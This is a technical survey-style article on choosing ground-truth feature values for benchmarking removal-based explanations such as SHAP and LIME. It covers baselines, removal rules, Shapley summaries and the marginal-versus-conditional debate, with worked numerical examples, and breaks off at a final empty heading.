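# Choosing the ground-truth feature values used to evaluate removal-based explanations

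## Removal-based explanations and what counts as a true value

A machine-learning model is a function, and each component of its input is called a feature. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and number of open accounts and return an estimated chance of default. An image classifier takes the brightness of thousands of pixels and returns a score for "dog". Modern models combine their features through so many operations that nobody can tell from the parameters which features drove a given output, so researchers have built tools that try to identify them afterwards. Many of these tools give each feature a score for a single prediction, called an attribution, which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

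Removal-based explanations are a large family of tools that simulate the absence of some features, run the model again and record how the output changes. Occlusion, an early example from image recognition, blanks out one patch of a picture at a time. LIME and SHAP, probably the two best-known examples, run the model on many copies of the input with some features removed and combine the results into a score for each feature.

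Explanations of the same prediction often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. To find out which methods to trust, researchers compare the scores with a ground-truth attribution, an answer they hold to be correct, usually in a synthetic setting where they control the data, the model or both. Researchers have to define this ground truth themselves, which involves the same decisions that distinguish the methods from one another.

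### Three choices behind every method

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods by three decisions. The first is how to remove a feature, since most models cannot accept an input with a missing value. The second is which model behaviour to measure as features are removed. The third is how to summarise the results, since a model with d features has 2^d subsets of features to test. When d is 20, that is more than a million results, too many for a reader to examine individually.

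Any answer to one of these questions can be combined with any answer to the others, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. The scheme also makes it easier to trace why methods disagree. Occlusion and RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image, both replace pixels with zeros and both explain the model's prediction, so they can differ only in how they summarize the results. SHAP and an older method, Quantitative Input Influence, explain the same behaviour and summarize it in the same way, but they replace missing features with different values.

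### What replaces a removed feature

Write x for the input whose prediction needs explaining (some papers call it the "explicand"), S for the set of features that stay, and S̄ for the features removed. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put three common removal rules into one formula, and it has room for others:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\bigl[f(x_S,\,z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

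The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are present. Computing it means keeping x's own values for the features in S, filling in the rest with values z drawn from a replacement distribution q, running the model f, and averaging over the draws. With all features present, v(S) equals the ordinary prediction f(x). The five rules below differ only in q.

1. Fixed baseline. The replacements come from a single chosen input b, so no averaging is necessary: $v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$. Zeros, column averages and gray pixels are common choices.
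2. Uniform draws. Each removed feature takes a random value anywhere in its range, independently of the others: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z_j\sim U_j}[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})]$, where $U_j$ is the uniform distribution over the range of feature j.
3. Independent draws from each feature's own distribution. Common values now turn up more often than rare ones, but each removed feature still varies separately: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z_j\sim p(X_j)}[f(x_S,z_{\bar S})]$.
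4. Marginal removal. The removed features come as a group from their joint distribution, which ignores the features kept: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{p(X_{\bar S})}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$. In practice the method copies them from the rows of a background sample.
5. Conditional removal. The removed features come from their distribution given the values of the features kept: $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

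In a hospital table with columns for age, height and weight, an explanation might keep a six-year-old patient's age and remove the other two values. Uniform draws may produce a six-year-old who is 190 cm tall and weighs 12 kg. Independent draws pair one patient's height with another patient's weight. Marginal removal takes both values from the same patient, so they are consistent with each other, but that patient may well be an adult. Conditional removal uses the heights and weights of six-year-olds. It is the only rule of the five designed to avoid off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

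Averaging over the removed features conditional on the kept ones is realistic, but the conditional expectation is hard to estimate. It requires the distribution of the removed features for every subset that might be kept, and a real dataset often has few rows that match the kept values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the data has exactly that height, so the average may rest on one row. Researchers therefore fit another model to estimate the conditional expectation, but they have no true value to check it against except in very simple cases, such as synthetic Gaussian data.

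A few methods outside the list train a separate model for each subset of features, and others replace the removed features with the output of an image generator. Covert and colleagues also hold that v(S) should not depend on the values of the removed features. By that standard, two well-known techniques do not fully remove features. Blurring a photograph leaves large shapes, such as a mountain, visible. LIME for tabular data replaces a category with any category except the original, so the result still depends on the original.

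The names are inconsistent, so anyone comparing papers has to check the formulas. Conditional removal is also called "observational". Marginal removal is called "interventional" in Sarpong and Commey's survey, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call it "Random Baseline" because it amounts to averaging over many fixed baselines. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) also has a "random baseline", but uses "interventional" for replacements that follow a causal structure among the features. The SHAP library's documentation lists a class named "Independent", which sounds like rule 3 but averages over a background dataset, as in rule 4.

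The term "interventional" comes from the study of causes. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish an object's features in the world from the numbers entered into the model. Setting one of those numbers by hand is an intervention on the model that leaves the remaining numbers at their usual joint distribution, and it implies nothing about causes outside the computer. Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer "marginal" for this reason. The label "SHAP value" is also ambiguous, because the method's original paper defined the scores by conditional removal and then approximated them by marginal removal. Researchers still disagree about whether conditional or marginal removal is right.

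### From many runs to one score

Most methods use the prediction itself, as in the definition of v above. Some instead measure the model's error by comparing the output for each subset with the true label y, using $-\ell(v(S),y)$, where ℓ is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. Others average that quantity over a whole dataset. This choice can change the sign of a feature's attribution. For example, if a model raises a patient's predicted risk because the patient smokes, but the patient stays healthy, smoking has a positive attribution for the prediction and a negative one for accuracy.

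As for the summary, the cheapest option is to remove one feature from the complete input and note the drop, $v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})$, with D the set of all features. One can equally start from nothing and add a single feature, $v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$. The most popular summary is the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a joint profit among players. It adds the features one at a time, notes how much v changes when feature i arrives, and averages that change over all possible orders:

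$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A small case shows the arithmetic. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂, let the two features be independent with averages 1 and 2, and let the input to explain be (3, 5). Independence means that rules 3, 4 and 5 all give the same v:

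- v(∅) = 2·1 + 1·2 = 4
- v({1}) = 2·3 + 3·2 = 12
- v({2}) = 2·1 + 1·5 = 7
- v({1,2}) = 2·3 + 3·5 = 21

If feature 1 arrives first, it raises v from 4 to 12, a gain of 8. If it arrives second, it raises v from 7 to 21, a gain of 14. Its Shapley value is the average, 11. Feature 2 gains 3 or 9, so its Shapley value is 6. The other summaries start from the same four numbers and end elsewhere:

| Summary | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
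|---|---|---|---|
| Add the feature to nothing | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Remove the feature from the full input | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Shapley value | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Mean output when the feature is present (RISE) | 16.5 | 14 | 30.5 |

The prediction exceeds the average output by 21 − 4 = 17, and only the Shapley values add up to that. The first three rows differ because the product x₁x₂ makes the effect of one feature depend on the other. In a purely linear model they would agree, and under marginal removal each would equal βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its distance from its average. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives this expression for the Shapley value.

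Removing features one at a time and computing Shapley values always rank two features in the same order, but they can rank three features differently. For example, suppose a model returns 10 if at least one of two alarms is on, and adds 1 if a third alarm is on. All three are on, and the baseline is "off". Removing them one at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, because either of the first two alarms is enough to produce the 10. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 1. The third alarm therefore ranks first by individual removal and last by Shapley value, and a benchmark that used either set of scores as ground truth would penalize a correct computation of the other.

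The Shapley value is a strong candidate for a summary because it is the only one that satisfies a certain list of fairness conditions, including that the scores add up to the total and that a player who never changes the total gets zero. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this uniqueness holds only for a given value function v, and the conditions don't determine which v to use. Different removal rules give different value functions, each with its own unique Shapley values.

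Exact Shapley values require v for every subset, so most software samples subsets or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. A method can then miss a benchmark's true values because it estimates its own v badly or because it accurately estimates a different v from the benchmark's. Readers cannot tell which from a single error figure.

### Three meanings of "feature value"

"Feature value" can mean three things in this literature, and a benchmark has to specify all of them. In the example above, the values of the explained input are 3 and 5. The replacement values come from distributions with averages 1 and 2. If the benchmark uses Shapley values, the attributions treated as true are 11 and 6.

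*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package in which all three are explicit. The package pairs synthetic datasets with small neural networks whose workings the developers set by hand. The simplest network returns a weighted sum of its inputs, and a feature's true attribution is the drop in output when that feature is set to zero. For a weight of 2 and an input of 3, the true value is 6. If the developers had replaced the feature with 1 instead of zero, the true value would be 4.

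Knowing a model's full computation does not by itself yield a true attribution, as other networks in the same package show. These networks compute logical formulas, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Zero is not a legal input, and Lee and colleagues found it hard to define a baseline for an arbitrary formula, so they supply no ground truth for such formulas and use a different kind of score. For a plain AND or OR, they do define a ground truth, by counting how many inputs would have to flip to change the output.

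### Truth about the model and truth about the data

Benchmarks also differ in whether their true values describe the data or the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes truth about the data, which concerns the process that produced the label, from truth about the model, which concerns the features that influence its output, including any it relies on by mistake.

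Chen, Janizek and colleagues illustrate the difference with two experiments, one on loans and one on genes. An applicant whom a bank has turned down wants to know what drove that bank's model. To imitate this, they trained a model on records from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them with their average values in that order, and measured how far the model's predicted odds of default fell. The score doesn't depend on whether real borrowers with those features repay their loans. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response has little interest in any particular model. They therefore took real gene measurements from leukemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, generated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, and counted how many of the 40 came near the top of each ranking. Here a model might use one gene as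 a stand-in for a correlated gene that actually affected the response, and an explanation that reported this faithfully would score lower. Marginal removal did better on the loans and conditional removal on the genes.

Ground truth about the data can be a yes-or-no table instead of a set of numbers. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) uses a table that records whether the rules that generated the synthetic data connect each feature to the target.

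Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, set out several meanings of feature irrelevance. The feature may have no statistical association with the outcome, or it may add no information once the other features are known. The best achievable prediction may be just as good without it. Changing it may have no causal effect on the outcome. The last meaning concerns the model, whose prediction function may not depend on the feature.

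Suppose a shop predicts ice cream sales from two readings of the same thermometer, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. Both readings are associated with sales, but a forecaster could drop either one without losing accuracy. Changing the number on the display would not change sales, so neither reading is a cause. If the shop's model uses only the Celsius reading, the Fahrenheit reading is irrelevant to the model. A benchmark could defensibly base the Fahrenheit reading's true value on its association with sales, the information it adds, its causal effect or the model's use of it, but these criteria do not all lead to the same value.

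A true value that describes the model can be defined in more than one way. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish features that never affect the function's output from features that affect it only away from the input being explained. For example, if a model's output depends on temperature only above 30 degrees, small changes in temperature don't affect it on a 15-degree day, but a removal rule that sometimes substitutes 35 degrees will measure an effect.

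Real datasets rarely come with either kind of truth. The truth about the data is missing because nobody has specified the process that generates loan defaults or tumours. Anyone with access to a trained model can run it on any input. With a fixed baseline and few enough features, they can compute exact Shapley values even for a model trained on real records. But this requires choosing a removal rule and a summary, which amounts to running one more explanation method, and there is no independent reason to call its output the truth. On natural data, replacing feature values may also create artefacts, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note, in which case the measured change partly reflects the model's response to an unusual input.

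Asking people to mark the important features does not solve this. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a study of heat maps for image classifiers, calls ground truth on real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined" because it depends on what the network has learned, which nobody knows in advance. For example, an outline drawn around a bird is not reliable ground truth for a classifier that may also use the background. The study instead uses synthetic images, made by pasting six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books.

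The labelling rule is known for synthetic data, but a network trained on the data may have learned a different rule. Lee and colleagues raise this point against OpenXAI, an earlier benchmark that derives its true attributions from its data generator. Those attributions are guaranteed to be correct only if the model is as accurate as possible, which is why Lee and colleagues wrote their networks by hand.

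## A known formula explained against different reference values

Even when a model's formula is known, several sets of attributions can be correct for it. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a model that adds up four inputs, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4) the output is 10, and most people would probably say that the features contributed 1, 2, 3 and 4. SHAP returns those numbers when the background sample is a single row of zeros.

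Geada and colleagues then replaced the zeros with 100 rows of random numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. All four attributions became negative: −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. These are also correct, since adding them to the average output over the random rows, 20.36, gives 10, up to rounding.

As in any linear model, each attribution depends on the feature's distance from its background average. Uniform draws from 0 to 10 average 5, so with enough rows the attributions approach (−4, −3, −2, −1). The input of 4 therefore gets an attribution of about −1 against this background, but 4 against a baseline of zero.

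Geada and colleagues find the negative numbers less intuitive and a poor reflection of how the model works. They also concede that picking zero took knowledge of the formula, which nobody has for a real model. But even knowing the formula doesn't clearly justify zero, because the same function can be written as 20 + (x₁ − 5) + (x₂ − 5) + (x₃ − 5) + (x₄ − 5), and anyone reading the contributions off that version would get −4, −3, −2 and −1. Chen and colleagues point out that multiplying a linear model's coefficient by the feature's value implicitly compares that value with zero, even though the product looks like a neutral measure of the feature's contribution. Benchmarks sometimes use that product as the ground truth without mentioning a baseline, as *Shapley Sets* (2023) does for a five-feature linear model.

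### Scoring one correct answer against another

Suppose a benchmark takes (1, 2, 3, 4) as its ground-truth attribution, and two methods each compute exact Shapley values for their own background sample. One uses a sample in which every feature averages 5. The other uses a sample in which the features average 0, 2, 4 and 6, which gives (1, 0, −1, −2).

| Comparison with (1, 2, 3, 4) | (−4, −3, −2, −1) | (1, 0, −1, −2) |
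|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Mean squared error | 25 | 14 |
| Largest attribution, ignoring sign | Feature 1 | Feature 4 |

Pearson correlation gives the method with averages of 5 a perfect score and the other method the worst possible score. The other method does better on squared error and on whether the top feature is feature 4, as it should be. Ranking (−4, −3, −2, −1) by magnitude reverses the correct order of the four features. Pearson correlation does not reflect this error because it ignores any constant shift, and here the shift happens to be 5 for every feature. XAI-Bench, a benchmark built on synthetic tables, reports both the correlation with exact Shapley values and the squared error.

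Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, found the same pattern in trained networks. They generated data from known sums of single-feature effects, including a feature X₂ that averages 2 and adds its value to the outcome. They applied Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For a sum of separate effects, it gives the same attributions as removing features. The attributions for X₂ centred on 2 with a baseline of zeros and on 0 with a baseline of averages, so a typical value of X₂ looked important with the first baseline and irrelevant with the second.

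In larger simulations, Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects across 1,000 test inputs. Methods that used the average as a single baseline did about as well as methods that averaged over many baselines. They then gave the methods 20 features, of which 10 affected the outcome, and checked which 10 had the largest attributions for each input. The single-baseline methods did clearly worse on this test. They conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. Their data had no correlated features or interactions, so the conclusion may not carry over to data with either.

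The problem can also be hard to see on real data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same model five times, each time with a new background sample of 100 rows. They compared every pair of runs and measured how often the difference exceeded a threshold derived from randomly generated explanations. The distance between attributions exceeded its threshold in 0% of comparisons, after rounding. On a dataset of borrowers, however, the top three features for one neural network differed by more than the threshold in 49% of comparisons, and the top feature changed in 43%. A small shift can reorder attributions that are close together. Some of this variation may come from SHAP's random choice of feature subsets, which was not fully controlled in the experiment.

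### Zero, average, neutral or chosen for contrast

A baseline of zeros is easy to apply, but zero only sometimes has a sensible meaning. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, contrasts a model of heat, where zero means no heat, with a model of fluid moving through porous material, where zero permeability blocks the flow. "Removing" a cell in the second model puts a wall there. The paper recommends choosing the baseline case by case, with an average for quantities such as permeability.

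Even where zero is a legal value, its meaning can depend on bookkeeping. Chen and colleagues take a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, and explain its prediction for a man of average height and weight. If the data code men as 0, gender gets an attribution of 0. If the data code men as 1, it gets −10. The model makes identical predictions either way. What changed is the person he is compared with: the zero stands for a man in one coding and for a woman in the other. (In both codings the baseline person is also zero inches tall.)

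A baseline of averages solves this problem. If half the people in the data are men, gender gets −5 under either coding, and his height and weight get 0 because they are average. But nobody in the data is half male and half female, and an average makes even less sense for a feature with several unordered categories. In an image, a region that looks like the average gets little credit, however much the model depends on it.

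When a model is nonlinear, using the average row as a baseline can give a different attribution from averaging the model's output over rows. Suppose a model returns x², and x is −1 or 1 equally often. For x = 1, the attribution is 1 if the baseline is the average value of x, which is 0. With a background sample, the attribution is 0, because the model returns 1 for every row.

Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral baseline, an input that contains no information, may not exist, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) finds that tabular data rarely have one. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) raises a related problem for models that classify microscope slides of tissue. These models take numerical encodings of image patches as input. In these encodings, a row of zeros may have an unintended meaning, and the dataset average tends to favour the more common class.

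Geada and colleagues try to define neutrality by the output instead. The user names a reference output, such as equal probabilities for every class, and the software generates inputs that produce it. This gives the sum of the attributions a clear meaning but does not determine the individual attributions. In the four-term sum, the baselines (0, 0, 0, 0) and (5, −5, 5, −5) both produce an output of 0, but the first gives attributions of (1, 2, 3, 4) and the second gives (−4, 7, −2, 9). Pliatsika proves a corresponding rule for background samples in *We need to explain our explanations*. Switching samples changes the total attribution by exactly the difference between their average outputs, but the rule does not determine how that total is divided.

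The remaining option is to choose the comparison the user cares about rather than a neutral one. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the contrast in the user's question should determine the background sample, because comparing a rejected applicant with the whole training set can make a feature look protective against rejection. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* explains a slide with a tumour using a baseline taken from slides without one.

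Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, borrow the method of property valuers, who price a home by comparing it with similar homes sold recently. They use one such home as the baseline, so every attribution refers to a difference the user can look up. They contrast this with the usual removal rules, under which a floor area of 1,360 square feet lowered one home's predicted price by $97,000 with marginal removal and $316,000 with conditional removal. The owner can't tell from either figure what size of home 1,360 square feet is being compared with. The drawback of using a single comparable home is that a different one would give different attributions.

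Pliatsika tests a chosen comparison group on synthetic data about survival-show auditions, where the decision rules are known. Men with a muscle score between 50 and 100 get a "maybe", but women with the same score also need a height above 50. A woman with a muscle score of 91 and a height of 47 gets a "no". When her result is explained against the whole population, her muscle score matters most. Pliatsika then explains a different output, whether the model would answer "maybe", and uses only people who received that answer as the background. Muscle now contributes nothing and gender is the main reason, which fits the rules, since a man with her measurements would get a "maybe". Because this test changes both the background and the output being explained, it doesn't show how much each change matters.

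Not every change of reference matters this much. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as unimportant if their distributions match. Geada and colleagues' results for a model of Californian house prices fit this view, since 100 random rows, 100 cluster centres and all 16,512 training rows gave very similar attributions. When they instead used reference inputs whose predicted price equalled the minimum in the training data, nearly every attribution turned positive.

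Cluster centres are less safe than that result suggests. In Xu and colleagues' housing data, using cluster centres shifted importance from a home's quality grade to its floor area. On the borrower data, Hwang and colleagues found that cluster centres gave steadier explanations from run to run. However, between 78% and 90% of these explanations differed from the full-data reference in their top three features by more than the threshold. They point out that this gap isn't simply an estimation error, because a compressed background defines a different set of true values.

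*OperatorSHAP* reports that switching the baseline between zeros and averages hardly affected its accuracy scores on two physical tasks. But it compared each explainer with reference values computed from that explainer's own baseline, so the scores show only that each came about equally close to its own target. The two targets could still be far apart. The baseline can also affect which method ranks first. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) ranks three gradient-based methods using black, average and blurred images as baselines, and gets a different order each time.

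### The same baseline with different summaries

Fixing the baseline doesn't determine how to summarize a feature's effect, as the earlier example of the three alarms showed. The simplest case is a model that returns 1 if x₁ OR x₂ is 1, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Each feature scores 0, 1 or ½, depending on the summary method.

Some explainers return a set of features instead of scores. A minimal sufficient subset produces the full prediction by itself but no longer does so if any feature is removed. For the OR model, x₁ alone and x₂ alone are both minimal sufficient subsets. The table adds the AND model, which returns 1 only if both inputs are 1.

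| Summary | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Add one feature | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Minimal sufficient subset | {x₁} or {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |

The subsets show whether the prediction needed both features or only one, which the Shapley values can't show because they are the same for both models. But if a benchmark lists only {x₁} as the truth for the OR model, it will mark an explainer wrong for returning {x₂}, which is just as good an answer.

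Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that Shapley explainers and subset explainers target different ground truths, usually without anyone saying so. One of their examples is a simple program that scores film reviews 0.9 if they contain "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls a film "nice" and "very good" scores 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}, the words in the rule that fired. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" gets about three times the credit of "very", although the program never reached its rule for "nice", because the Shapley value counts the effect "nice" would have had if other words had been missing.

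Camburu and colleagues don't think either approach is always better. In another example, a program adds up the sentiments in a beer review that praises the appearance, praises the smell and criticizes the taste. Smell and taste cancel exactly, so the minimal sufficient subset contains only the appearance, and a reader wouldn't learn that the program also used the other two. The Shapley values include all three, but they give the word "smell" 0.15 and the word "taste" 0.03, although the program treats the two aspects alike.

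Removing words can also create effects that were not in the original text. One program scores only the smell of a beer and links each opinion to the nearest aspect in the sentence. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it should ignore "horrible". But once "Tastes" is removed, the program links "horrible" to the smell, so "Tastes" gets twice the Shapley value of "peculiar", the word that determined the score. Camburu and colleagues defend using these toy programs on the grounds that nobody knows the right answer for a large network, and that networks sometimes rely on simple combinations of words.

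Intuition doesn't settle the matter either. The original SHAP paper describes a study in which people divided the credit for max(5, 4, 0), presented as a story about three people earning money together. It reports that all of them chose 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues object that the paper didn't give the number of participants or their instructions. For min(1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are ½ and ½, whereas Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because changing the 3 slightly wouldn't change the minimum. The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients calls the choice between these answers subjective.

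Some published comparisons test subset explainers and Shapley explainers on the same synthetic data. These comparisons may be fair, since Camburu and colleagues found no conflict between the two kinds of ground truth in the datasets they checked. However, the papers don't mention that their fairness depends on the data.

### Cards and checklists

Camburu and colleagues ask researchers to state which explanation a method is meant to find. Sarpong and Commey more recently proposed a ten-item checklist that includes the exact output being explained, what counts as one feature, the baseline or background sample, the value function, the sampling budget and the method's known weaknesses. Their sample entry for a credit model specifies 14 columns, 1,000 reference rows from the training data and an exact computation. They consider dependence on the baseline a fault only when researchers fail to report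 the baseline or present their attributions as the only correct ones.

Pliatsika's "Shapley Card" is meant to accompany an individual explanation. It records the explanation's purpose, the person, model and output being explained, whom that person is compared with, how features are grouped, how missing values are filled in, and any approximations and their error.

Pliatsika argues that a standard configuration would fix the question, which may not be the one the user is asking. This is her reply to the objection that a standard configuration would be simpler, since users would have less to read and could compare results across models. She also argues that even with complete knowledge of cause and effect, somebody would still have to choose the reference population and the output to explain, so there would still be more than one correct Shapley value.

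A benchmark would need two entries that the card lacks. The card assumes Shapley values, so it has no field for a different summary, such as removing one feature at a time. It also doesn't record how the benchmark measures distance from its true values. In the four-term sum, that choice determined whether the result was a perfect correlation or a completely reversed ranking.

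## Correlated features and exact Shapley values in XAI-Bench

When features are correlated, choosing a background sample doesn't settle the true values, because marginal and conditional removal use the same data in different ways. The difference appears even for f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁, a model that never uses its second feature. Suppose both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The two rules agree on three of the four values of v:

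- v(∅) = 0, the average output
- v({1}) = 2, because x₁ alone determines the output
- v({1,2}) = 2, the prediction itself

They disagree about v({2}), the expected output when x₂ is 1 and x₁ is missing. Marginal removal draws x₁ from its usual distribution, which averages 0, so v({2}) = 0. Conditional removal draws x₁ from cases in which x₂ is 1. In those cases x₁ averages 0.8, the correlation times x₂, so v({2}) = 1.6. Averaging each feature's gain over the two possible orders gives the Shapley values:

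| Removal rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½[(2 − 0) + (2 − 0)] = 2 | ½[(0 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0 |
| Conditional | ½[(2 − 0) + (2 − 1.6)] = 1.2 | ½[(1.6 − 0) + (2 − 2)] = 0.8 |

Conditional removal gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the model does not use. For this model and input, the unused feature's attribution always equals the correlation.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. One model returns x₁ and another returns x₂, so they make identical predictions on any data that could occur. For the input (1, 1), marginal removal gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, while conditional removal gives (½, ½) for both. A third model, 100x₁ − 99x₂, also makes the same predictions, but its marginal attributions are 100 and −99. Much of the dispute over the two rules is about whether these models should have the same explanation.

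### The case for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues argue that v(S) should measure the effect of setting the features in S to their values. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) restate this argument in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. A conditional expectation does not isolate that effect, because observing one feature also changes what to expect of the others. In the first example, changing x₂ alone does not change the model's output. The 0.8 that conditional removal gives x₂ comes entirely from the relationship between the two features in the data.

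Sundararajan and Najmi turn this intuition into a condition called Dummy, which requires zero attribution for any feature that never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. This is stricter than the usual Shapley condition that a player who never changes the total gets nothing. Under conditional removal, adding x₂ to the empty set raises the total v from 0 to 1.6, so its attribution of 0.8 satisfies the usual condition but violates Dummy.

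Using health survey data from 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model was not given body mass index (BMI), and marginal removal assigned BMI no importance. When they included BMI among the features to be explained, conditional removal assigned it some importance and reduced the relative importance of the other four.

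So adding a column that the model never uses can change a conditional explanation. In the thermometer example, adding eight more identical displays would cut each display's attribution from 1/2 to 1/10, although the model would still use only one. A benchmark that uses conditional values as ground truth must therefore specify which features it includes, even those the model doesn't use.

### The case for conditional removal

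*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treats SHAP's original definition, which used conditional removal, as the target. On this view, marginal removal is a shortcut that works for independent features, and the 2 and 0 in the first example are estimation errors. The paper proposes several ways to estimate the conditional distribution. One assumes that the features are Gaussian, another uses a more flexible model called a Gaussian copula, and a third gives more weight to rows that resemble the input on the kept features.

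A more general objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur. A model's training doesn't constrain what it does with such inputs, so two models that behave identically in use can get very different explanations. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) explains how a developer could exploit this. If the other features determine a person's sex, the developer can replace sex in the model's formula with an expression that computes it from those features. The new model makes the same decisions, including any biased ones, but marginal removal gives sex an attribution of zero.

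They tested a version of this on census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The networks before and after this further training made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Averaged over the data, the marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, whereas conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks.

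Zero is arguably the correct attribution for describing the second network's mechanism, since the network no longer used that column. But it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether decisions vary with sex. Chen and colleagues note that conditional attributions can expose a model that uses proxies for an excluded attribute, but that a simple analysis of correlations can also find proxies.

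A more hostile example is harder to dismiss. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) altered models that relied only on a sensitive feature such as race. According to Taufiq and colleagues, the altered models still relied on that feature for realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that explainers create. The explanations then gave the sensitive feature no credit, so in this case marginal removal misses even the column that the model uses for its actual decisions.

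Frye and colleagues also compared the rules on data with a known correct explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each, and 99% of the points were normal. In a normal point, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five were readings of the opposite value. An outlier-detection model classified every point correctly, and the researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct only if those five features had the five largest attributions.

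A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional removal had a much lower error rate at every noise level. Marginal removal does worse because it creates new outliers. If we keep feature 7 from a point whose hidden value is 1 and fill in the rest from a point whose hidden value is 0, feature 7 looks anomalous even though it was normal in the original point. The ground truth in this test comes from how the outliers were made, and a model can classify every point correctly without relying equally on those five features. However, the model's outputs on the spliced points do support Frye and colleagues' diagnosis.

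Covert and colleagues offer an argument from probability theory in *Explaining by Removing*. A classifier's output is a forecast given all the features, so they ask what v(S) must be if it is to be the same forecaster's prediction given only some of them. By the law of total probability, that prediction has to average the full forecasts, weighted by how likely the missing values are given the known ones:

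$$P(y\mid x_S)=\sum_{x_{\bar S}}P(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,P(y\mid x_S,x_{\bar S})$$

This is conditional removal, and no other value function satisfies the rules of probability for the actual distribution of the features. Suppose a medical record contains two copies of the same test result, and half of all patients test positive. A model reads the first copy and predicts a 90% chance of disease if it is positive and 10% if it is negative. If the second copy is positive and the first is missing, a forecaster who knows they are copies should still say 90%, but marginal removal gives 50%. The argument is convincing if v(S) is meant to be a forecast from partial information. Janzing and colleagues want v(S) to describe what happens when someone sets the model's inputs, which doesn't need to be a coherent forecast.

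Conditional removal also comes closer to describing the data. Frye and colleagues show that, for a model that has learned the true probabilities, v(S) is the true probability of the label given the features in S. They checked this on a survey of drug use by training a model to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features and computed Shapley values from the models' accuracies. The results agreed with the conditional values for the original model. This helps show which features carry information about the label, but it depends on having a good model.

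### Purposes, causes and compromises

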